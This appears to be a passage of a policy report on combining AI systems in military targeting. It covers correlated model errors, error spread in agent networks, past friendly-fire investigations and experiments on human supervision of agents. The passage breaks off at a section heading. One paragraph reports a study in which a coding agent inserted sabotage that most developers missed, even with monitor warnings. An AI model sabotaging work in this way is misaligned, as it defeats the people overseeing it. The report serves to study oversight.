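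If the second classifier's errors are independent of the first's, the two together flag 90 per cent of the 90 hostile vehicles, which is 81, and 10 per cent of the 90 others, which is 9. A vehicle that both flag is then hostile 90 per cent of the time (81 out of 90). If the classifiers instead err on exactly the same vehicles, the second flags the same 180 as the first, and the chance remains 50 per cent. The second opinion has added nothing. Between the extremes, even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit:

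| Correlation between errors | Hostile vehicles that both flag | Other vehicles that both flag | Chance that a vehicle both flag is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 82.8 | 25.2 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% |
| 1 (identical) | 90 | 90 | 50% |

In every row, both developers' test reports correctly give a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. To find out which row applies, somebody has to run both classifiers on the same vehicles and count how often they fail together. An officer could not learn this from further tests of either classifier alone, however many were run. The joint test requires access to both systems and to realistic cases where the answer is known.

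There is good evidence that language models from different developers make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, it was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent for random guessing.

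Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

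These results may not carry over to targeting, because they come from language models answering exam questions and rating CVs, whereas a classifier for drone footage works on images. The headline measure is also calculated only from cases where both models are wrong, so it does not give the correlation in the table, which depends on how often both are wrong. If an exam's answer key is mistaken, two models that answer correctly are both marked wrong, which may explain part of the agreement between accurate models. Even so, if an integrator assumes that models from different suppliers make independent errors, the best available data contradict that assumption.

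Using one model to check another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for marking the others, a common shortcut when nobody has the true answers. Each model used as the standard inflated the weaker models' marks, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the standard contained the same error. Commanders who buy a second model to catch the first one's mistakes should therefore ask which of those mistakes it catches.

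Kim and colleagues' finding complicates the case for buying from several companies. Richard and colleagues recommend a variety of suppliers because systems built on one or two models can all fail at once. Their advice is still sensible, since models from the same company shared more errors than models from different ones, but the models of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements should not be treated as independent checks on one another. Variety can also make coordination harder. In the driving experiment, the unspecialised models coordinated well, presumably because they were the same model and behaved alike. An integrator wants similar systems for acting together but different ones for checking each other, and may need the same two programs to do both.

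### The effect of wiring

The same agents can perform differently depending on which agents receive output from which others. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) defines the usual patterns. In an independent arrangement, three agents work on the same input without communicating, and a mechanical rule combines their answers. In a centralised arrangement, specialists report to an agent that summarises their work. In a sequential arrangement, each agent passes its work to the next. In a decentralised arrangement, the agents answer separately, then revise their answers after seeing each other's.

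*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error through such networks much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. Early on, the spread depends on how readily an agent adopts the error from another agent (β), the rate at which agents that hold the error drop it (δ), and a measure of how densely the network connects the agents (ρ(A)). At each step, the number of agents in error is multiplied by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A), so the error spreads if βρ(A) is greater than δ and dies out if it is smaller.

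For example, if four agents with β = 0.2 and δ = 0.3 sit in a ring and each reads only one neighbour, ρ(A) is 1 and the factor is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the error shrinks by 10% at each step. If every agent reads the other three, ρ(A) is 3 and the factor is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so the error grows by 30% at each step. Since β and δ are unchanged, the difference comes only from which agents read which. An integrator who gives every system access to every other to improve shared awareness may be making this change.

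It is less clear whether a central coordinator helps. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a job split among several agents, which fails if any error remains at the end. With five agents that each err 2 per cent of the time, the job fails about 9.6 per cent of the time, nearly five times as often as with a single agent. If a coordinator catches three errors out of four, the failure rate drops to about 2.5 per cent. By contrast, *From Spark to Fire* fitted its model to a centralised arrangement and found a recovery rate of zero, with the error eventually reaching the whole group. The two results are compatible because a coordinator can stop an error if it checks what it receives, but will spread the error to everyone if it only passes it on.

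*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* also cites measured "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones. By the paper's own bound, a group of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, agents that err more in a group than alone, or a different way of counting. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two different factors, one that compares error rates and one that estimates the extra computation caused by coordination failures. A contractor who quotes an amplification factor should have to say which kind it is.

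Richard and colleagues cite studies in which the software framework connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. But they also cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent coordination designs, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same system. Many published claims that one way of connecting agents outperforms another may therefore reflect only random variation. For a commander, this means that a test of the assembled system may be too imprecise to show whether a change in how the agents are connected has done any harm.

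### Is "emergence" just a name for poor engineering?

A sceptical engineer could object that these were ordinary faults that a competent team would have found, and that "emergent" is too generous a word for them. On this view, somebody should have passed on the fact that no analyst had checked the flag, and somebody should have known not to multiply two error rates that had a common cause.

Research on failures of multi-agent systems partly supports the objection. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that groups of agents often do little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. The published version draws on more than 1,600 annotated records of runs by seven popular systems, on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Cemri, Pan and colleagues read 150 of these closely with expert annotators, who agreed well with one another,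 and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. Most of these failures resemble those of badly run human projects. The study also found room for improvement through better design.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that one can predict which types of failure an arrangement is prone to from its specification alone, at least at the coarse level of that experiment. If this holds more widely, integrators could, for example, add a check to a chain that tends towards false confidence, even if nobody can predict which report will trigger the problem.

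But *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* also concludes that the failures it found need more sophisticated solutions than exist today. It studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so its findings may not hold for current systems. *DCFA* (September 2026) still describes why and how agent systems depart from their intended course as a critical research gap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) offers a new classification of communication failures to help monitors spot trouble early. It allows several labels per failure because several causes often interact. It examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same faults occur in discussions that end well, and a monitor's false alarms cannot be estimated without that information.

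The objection is right that emergent behaviour has ordinary causes. The definition used here allows for this, since it concerns what tests of the parts revealed and leaves open whether a full explanation exists. But the objection wrongly assumes that some team was in a position to find the fault. In the convoy case, the people who knew the relevant facts worked for State B, State C and the integrator. A single company that owned all the programs could have brought them together, but the organisations in the coalition update their programs separately and may not show each other the code. Two developers can also each do excellent work and still make correlated errors, producing classifiers that fail on the same trucks. Better engineering would prevent many of these failures, perhaps most, but someone first has to be given the access and authority to do it.

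### Behaviour that can be bounded

People can limit what a system does without predicting it. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each action an agent proposes against written rules before it is carried out, and blocks any action that breaks them. This check does not depend on how the agents arrived at the proposal.

Such rules work best when a simple program can check them. The program can confirm that coordinates lie outside a protected zone, that a flag is less than an hour old, that a named analyst has signed the flag, or that the system has proposed no more than ten targets in the past hour. The rule requiring an analyst's signature would have stopped the convoy strike, whatever the orchestration layer wrote in its summary. A rule against attacking civilians is harder to check because the program would have to determine who is in the trucks, and for that it would depend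 on the same classifiers that had already been wrong.

Some rules hold only with a stated probability, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. More use therefore means more failures. At the Iran war's average of about 173 targets a day, a safeguard that works for 99.9 per cent of targets would fail about once every six days.

Another way to bound behaviour is to restrict where and for what purpose people use the system. Makers of automated cars state the roads, weather and speeds for which they designed a car, and test within those limits. Richard and colleagues think that commanders could similarly trust a system for one role under stated conditions. But they acknowledge that war is harder to describe in advance than a road, and that an enemy will try to push the system outside its limits. Conditions can also change while the system's location and task stay the same,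 as when refugees in surplus army trucks arrive at night in a desert where a system is approved for tracking armoured columns.

A checker cannot restore an option that an agent has already discarded, and it has no effect on orders that bypass it. If State C sends its planner's proposals straight to its own missile battery, a checker in the coalition's orchestration layer will never receive them.

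## What do past failures of linked military systems show?

Armed forces linked radars, ships, aircraft and databases long before they had AI agents, and they have sometimes killed the wrong people while using these linked systems. Official investigators have examined several cases in detail. Often, someone elsewhere in the system had information that would have prevented the attack, but it did not reach the person who fired.

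### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The cruiser exchanged radar tracks with other American warships, including the frigate USS Sides, over a data link. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military aircraft.

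The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. The airliner climbed steadily inside its assigned corridor, but the crew of Vincennes told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

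The F-14 label probably came from a mismatch between two pieces of equipment. Military crews identify aircraft partly by IFF (identification friend or foe), in which one side sends a radio query and the other's transponder answers with a code. An operator on Vincennes queried the airliner and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the equipment accepted answers only from a set distance, and this setting did not follow the selected target automatically. If the operator left it at the airport's distance while the airliner flew away, the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. The investigators found this plausible but could not prove it. The code appeared only once, yet the F-14 label stayed in the system.

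The reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was losing height, although according to the tapes his own console would have shown it climbing. The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why the testimony differed from the recordings. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, accepted that stress and fatigue had led the man to fit what he saw to what he expected.

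The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers an explanation involving the data link. Warships on a link give each object a shared track number. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. When its computer matched the aircraft to one Sides was tracking, it adopted Sides's number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers then asked about 4474, his crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

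The two accounts do not fit together neatly. The executive summary of the 1988 investigation gives the airliner the number 4131 within seconds of detection and mentions no other. Crist described a man volunteering reports, whereas the naval historians describe an answer to a question. Both things may have happened, and a true report about one aircraft could have reinforced a false one about another. The choice of explanation affects the remedy. Stress calls for different training or selection of crews, while a recycled number calls for a change in how ships merge their tracks. (The 1988 investigators did have specialists examine the data link, so they had not simply overlooked it.)

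Two people were well placed to catch the mistake. Rogers's adviser on air defence had a console in front of him that would have shown the altitude, but he passed on the reports without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". David Carlson, the captain of Sides, had concluded from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not transmit this view because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* also reports that Carlson thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

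Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that report alone was unlikely to have settled the issue, because the aircraft was still approaching, it did not answer warnings and Rogers had very little time. Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and collected accurate data. He found no culpable conduct aboard and held Iran principally responsible.

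The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no officer or sailor would be disciplined. A covering memorandum to the US Department of Defense report called for an administrative censure to be withdrawn. The United States later paid $61.8 million in compensation without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*.

### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

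On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. All 26 people aboard died, including British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The fighters and the helicopters belonged to the same coalition operation, which kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with controllers aboard, was there to warn and direct both.

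The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office. The pilots picked up two radar contacts and said they tried and failed to identify them electronically. They reported the contacts to the AWACS twice, but nobody aboard told them about the helicopters. Each pilot then made a single pass, at a speed and distance that made him unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman could not positively identify them but did not tell him.

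The Air Force's accident board described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the coalition's headquarters, continued with a failure to integrate the Army's helicopter flights with Air Force operations, and ended with mistakes by the AWACS crew and the pilots. Afterwards the Pentagon made hundreds of changes. One that required no new technology was to print the Black Hawks' flight times on the daily order that assigns aircraft their missions.

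Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, argued in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000) that no single failure was enough to cause the shootdown. The pilots expected any unknown helicopter to be hostile, and they saw an ambiguous shape. Several people aboard the AWACS could have spoken up, but each had some reason to think the helicopters were someone else's responsibility. The Army and the Air Force had long run their flights as largely separate operations. A change at any one of these levels might have saved the helicopters.

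Snook calls the underlying process practical drift. Planners write rules for the whole operation as if its units will have to work closely together. On most days the units barely affect one another, so each adapts the rules to its own work without causing harm. But each unit keeps assuming that the others follow the original rules. When the units come to depend on one another, several of these assumptions can prove wrong at once.

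The convoy strike followed a similar pattern. The developers in States B and C each relied on somebody else to check the targets, which was reasonable in the setting they had designed for. Software updates could cause the same drift if each developer adapts its program to its main users and relies on the other programs staying the same.

GAO found that the accident board got some details wrong and left out others. The board's president mistakenly blamed the missing electronic reply on a wrong code in the helicopters. The board did not discuss the pilots' duty to report an unknown aircraft to the senior officer aboard the AWACS. It also repeated testimony that this officer could not have stopped the attack, although other evidence showed that he had the authority to do so. Officials told GAO that discipline among the F-15 pilots had been poor and that they saw no reason for the pilots to engage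 so urgently. An inquiry can therefore trace an organisation's faults and still overlook individuals' choices.

The military justice process covered 14 officers. A court-martial tried and acquitted one. Another received a letter of reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no adverse action. The Air Force chief of staff later took further measures because some officers' performance evaluations had not reflected their failures. The auditors found no evidence of improper influence over these outcomes but could not rule it out because the Pentagon refused to let them interview the officials who made the decisions.

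### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. MIT Technology Review reports that Patriot computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. The crews therefore had to decide whether to believe a computer's classification when a missile launch could depend on it.

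The Register (2004) summarises the British defence ministry's findings on the Tornado. The aircraft's IFF had failed. The battery's American crew was inexperienced and relied heavily on technology, but lacked equipment that could have helped it recognise the Tornado as friendly. The British inquiry noted that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to identify the Tornado, even without a working IFF, if it had had a wider picture of the airspace.

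The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined all three incidents. According to SpaceNews, the published summary of its classified report concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater role in choosing targets. It also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that nobody could combine data from the Patriot radar and other battlefield sensors. According to an earlier Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

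These findings suggest that more human involvement may not be enough to prevent such errors. A crew that was out of practice at tracking aircraft and could not see data from other sensors would have had little basis for overruling the icon. With more decisions to make but no more information, the crew might have made the same errors as often as the system did.

The board called Patriot a substantial success, and Fox News reports that it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven objects, 18 per cent of them friendly. Patriot must have misidentified a far smaller share of the friendly aircraft it encountered, since many flew past the batteries safely. But friendly aircraft were common over Iraq and enemy missiles were rare, so even a low error rate could mean that a large share of the objects shot down were friendly.

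Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the problem "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had fixed it properly. One possible reason is that identification depends on equipment in the battery, in the aircraft and in the network between them, so no single programme had to pay for the fix. The board's published findings are more about equipment and practice than individual fault.

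### USS Gettysburg and the aircraft lost over Kuwait

On the night of 21 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two F/A-18s from its own carrier group in the Red Sea after mistaking them for anti-ship missiles. One aircraft narrowly escaped. The other was lost, but its crew ejected and survived.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes rapid missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy said that Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the group, that the group lacked cohesion, and that the cruiser lacked "forceful backup". This term means that colleagues challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough to stop it. The shootdown came about a week after the group entered the Red Sea. Vincennes had a similar weakness in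 1988, when an adviser repeated what he had heard even though he had the altitude in front of him.

The investigators judged Gettysburg's captain more harshly than earlier investigators had judged Rogers. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. A senior Navy official told reporters that everyone involved had faced accountability measures, which could range from loss of a watch qualification to proceedings under military law. He said he felt no obligation to publish the results, so the public does not know who faced which measures.

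Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in early March 2026. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at them (cited in NDTV, *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*). All six crew members survived. Kuwait opened its own investigation (Zee News, *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*). By September the Congressional Research Service was listing the losses as friendly fire (cited in Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*).

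It is well established that friendly forces shot the aircraft down, but officials have not explained why. Their statements do not establish whether the aircraft exchanged identification codes, whether the two countries' systems shared a faulty track, or whether AI was involved. Until someone publishes findings on the cause, the incident is not evidence about the dangers of linking allies' systems.

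### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. Iranian media put the total at 168.

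As of mid-October, the Pentagon had still not released its internal report. Most of what is public about its contents comes from a Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous officials. This evidence is weaker than the published reports on the Vincennes and Black Hawk incidents, and the final findings may differ.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound. Satellite images showed walls between the two by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for preparing targets, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. That database continued to list the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

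Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven at the time and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, an example of automation bias. Palantir answered that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", as Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports. If both accounts are right, these staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had agreed to provide. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies.

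Two other safeguards were weak. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare proposed target lists, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, although many teams worked in parallel and had prepared targets beforehand. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

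The role of AI in choosing the school is unproven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign, but the published accounts do not establish that it proposed the school. There is also no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The mistaken entry was years old and could have misled people who used no AI at all. The officials' accounts concern how people used the software. They say that it let people work faster and that some users believed it was checking more than it was.

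A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report is not binding, and the White House dismissed it. Iran says it has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian media. In October the Pentagon said only that its investigation was continuing. Congress was considering provisions that would force the Pentagon to hand over its report.

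### What the cases have in common

| Case | What the forces had linked | What failed between the parts | Known outcome for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Two ships' radar tracks, IFF, displays and crew | IFF setting may have stayed on the airport; a track number changed | No discipline |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Fighters, helicopters and AWACS | AWACS crew did not tell the pilots about the helicopters | One acquittal, one non-judicial punishment, nine administrative letters |
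| Patriot, 2003 | Batteries, aircraft IFF and headquarters | Crews lacked data from other sensors | Published findings mainly on equipment and practice |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruiser, carrier and aircraft | Ship and group had trained too little together | Measures taken but not published |
| Minab, 2026 (provisional) | Intelligence databases, Maven and planners | A 2019 warning did not reach the targeting database | Pentagon report unreleased in mid-October |

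In several of these cases, people made a reasonable but false assumption about a neighbouring part of the system. Carlson assumed that the crew of Vincennes could see more than he could. Some officers at Central Command assumed that Maven would detect stale intelligence. Testing a single component would not have revealed these assumptions, because they were held by people using other components. This part of the evidence applies fairly directly to combined AI systems, since people will still have to decide how far to trust information from other parts of the system.

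The evidence about the machines applies less well to AI agents. A track number is a fixed label, and once engineers know that a computer reassigned it, they can reproduce the fault. The Vincennes tapes even recorded which buttons operators pressed. Because an AI agent's wording varies from run to run, a replay might not reproduce what a captain had read. Apart from Minab, where the role of AI is unclear, these cases involved older automation and provide no evidence about agents that carry memories from one watch to the next, or about language models that share errors.

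These failures also do not show that linking systems makes mistaken attacks more frequent. Investigators study disasters, and nobody has counted how often a shared track or a second radar prevented one. The Tornado's attackers and the planners of the Minab strike both had too few connections, and a working link might have saved lives in each case. This is the strongest argument for linking systems that the designers of Maven or Agent Network could draw from this history.

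Investigators can also find an operator's error more easily than a fault between systems. A recording shows what one person did at a given second, but to find a fault between two systems, investigators must compare records from both, which may come from two organisations. Blame can then fall on the person nearest the weapon, even if that person controlled little of what happened. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Not all the investigations described here follow that pattern. The Patriot findings focused on equipment, and the auditors criticised the Black Hawk board for saying too little about the pilots.

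Disciplinary proceedings are narrower than investigations because they have to identify something a particular person did wrong. The Black Hawk board traced the 26 deaths to failures at every level from the coalition's headquarters down to the cockpit. That account may well be accurate, but it also allowed each officer to point to everyone else's failures, which may be one reason the deaths led to a single trial and no conviction.

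## How much can a commander know about many AI systems at once?

A commander of a combined system has to understand both the battlefield and the software that describes it. The British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish treat these as separate conditions of human control in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Situation understanding means knowing enough about events to make an informed choice. System understanding means knowing the state of the software, where its information came from, how accurate it is and why it recommends what it does. The officer in the convoy case knew roughly what was on the road but almost nothing about the programs that had supplied that information.

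### What the officer has to know

Endsley's three levels of situational awareness apply to the software as well as the trucks. Perception means knowing which programs contributed to the line of text on the officer's screen. Comprehension means knowing how those programs depend on one another and whether they still work as they did in testing. Projection means knowing what the weapons and the programs will do once she approves.

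| What she needs to know | Answer in the convoy case | Who could have told her |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems contributed? | A classifier, a movement tool, a planner and the orchestration layer | The integrator |
| What do their reports have in common? | Both reports on the column depended on the same trucks fleeing the same bombardment | Only someone who compared the two reports |
| What has changed since testing? | The coalition now used State B's flags before an analyst had checked them | State B's headquarters, together with the integrator |
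| What happens if she approves? | State C's missile launches, and the programs may record the column as a confirmed enemy unit | State C's engineers and the integrator |

The change since testing was in how people used the movement tool, so a list of software versions would not have revealed it.

It is also easy to overlook how her approval affects the software. If the orchestration layer stores the approval, the next flag on that road will seem to fit a known enemy unit, even though her decision added no evidence about who was in the trucks. The software could then present her own judgement as intelligence to her or to the officer on the next watch.

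She could not have gathered all this in four minutes. Somebody could have briefed her before her shift on the missing check and on what an approval sets off. But the programs that contribute to a report, and the sources they share, vary from report to report, so that information has to come with each one.

### Does awareness belong to a person or to the whole arrangement?

Endsley treats situational awareness as a state of a person's mind. A display may hold all the right data, but nobody is aware of the situation until someone understands the data. A team has good awareness if each member knows what they need to know for their own job.

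In *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), Neville Stanton and colleagues instead treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Different people and devices hold different parts of the knowledge, and the system works well if each part reaches the person or device that needs it in time. People with different jobs do not need the same picture of the situation, and one person can make up for what another does not know.

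The distributed view describes the convoy strike well. People in the coalition had facts that would have given the officer reason to hesitate, but nobody told her, just as nobody aboard the AWACS told the F-15 pilots about the helicopters. The remedy would be better communication, and the officer would not necessarily need to understand every program.

But the distributed view fits poorly with a commander's personal responsibility. An inquiry can ask an officer what she knew, but it cannot question an arrangement of people and machines. If the knowledge existed somewhere in the coalition but nobody was responsible for passing it on, the theory explains the failure without identifying anyone who should have prevented it. Endsley's view does identify a person, though it can require her to know more than any human could learn.

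One way to combine the two is to leave knowledge distributed but require the commander to know whom to ask about each program, how long an answer takes and what to do if none comes. Similarly, a ship's captain doesn't know the state of every pump but relies on an engineer to report a serious fault. This works because the engineer knows which faults matter to the captain. State B's developers, by contrast, did not know that an unchecked flag could lead to a strike, so they had no reason to call the officer.

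### When an inference looks like an observation

In Richard and colleagues' naval example, the relieving officer cannot tell which items on the map the system has inferred. Suppose that at two in the morning a radar detects a ship heading north at 12 knots and then loses it. The system moves the ship's symbol as if the ship had kept its course and speed, so by four o'clock the symbol is 24 nautical miles north of the last detection. If the ship instead turned round at once and headed south at the same speed, it is now 24 nautical miles south of that point and 48 from its symbol.

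Navigators have long estimated positions in this way, but by convention they mark an estimate differently from a measured position. An AI agent may also infer which port the ship is heading for, and then use that conclusion to interpret the movements of other ships.

The system in the example also chooses which sensors to query, based on its own assessment of where the picture is incomplete. If it wrongly treats the ship's position as settled, it will direct the sensors elsewhere, and nothing will correct the mistake. Richard and colleagues point out that the completeness of the picture then depends partly on the system being tested.

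Designers could label every item on the map with its source and time, but thousands of labels would clutter it. It might be enough to show the last actual observation whenever an officer selects something as a possible target. The system would then have to store observations separately from estimates, because a display cannot recover the difference later.

### What experiments with AI agents have found

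Most of the recent experiments on supervising AI agents involve programmers, who already use agents heavily and whose results researchers can check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two it contained an error that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

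Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed more of the silent errors (57 per cent) than beginners (17 per cent), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds in a headquarters, an officer who knows how the enemy moves its trucks would supervise AI systems better than one whose only advantage is using AI tools every day.

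A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about the same share of silent errors after a visible failure as before one (40 and 39 per cent).

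The experiment also tested whether an observer could tell who was checking properly. Typing speed, cursor movements and heart measurements did not distinguish successful checks from failures, and eye movements did not do so reliably. People who caught an error spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, against 43 per cent for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the code.

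Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of whether they had caught an error than their confidence was. The 16 people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught the error. Asking an officer how carefully she checked a recommendation may therefore be more useful than asking how sure she is of it. People use such scales differently, so her answers are best compared with her own earlier ones.

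Supervising several agents adds the work of keeping track of them. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers who ran several coding agents at once. Most ran between two and four, most commonly three. Even so, they missed agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

Nobody can read everything that several agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents writing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. Someone supervising three agents that wrote continuously could read only about one word in twenty, even without pausing to think.

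Long and colleagues then tested a tool with a planning screen, a log and a dashboard on 16 developers. The developers completed tasks 63 per cent faster with the tool and supervised about one more agent at peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. Military officers with a similar tool might run more agents without understanding any of them better.

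Deliberate deception is even harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not given the alerts much thought. Programmers don't usually expect their tools to sabotage their work, whereas soldiers have more reason to expect it because an enemy may be trying to corrupt their systems.

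*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers an explanation for results like these. According to the paper, a person who approves an agent's actions has to judge each step as an expert would, follow the overall plan and foresee side effects, all while trying to get their own work done. Current interfaces do little to help.

Human supervision can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which people and agents working together outperformed agents alone. Organisations that deploy agents also rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and about three-quarters relied mainly on human evaluation.

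The same paper describes a way to measure how much human review a system needs. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when they worked alone, but to bring both up to 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A ministry that compared the two on accuracy alone would miss that one needs about a third more reviewing.

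### Fan-out

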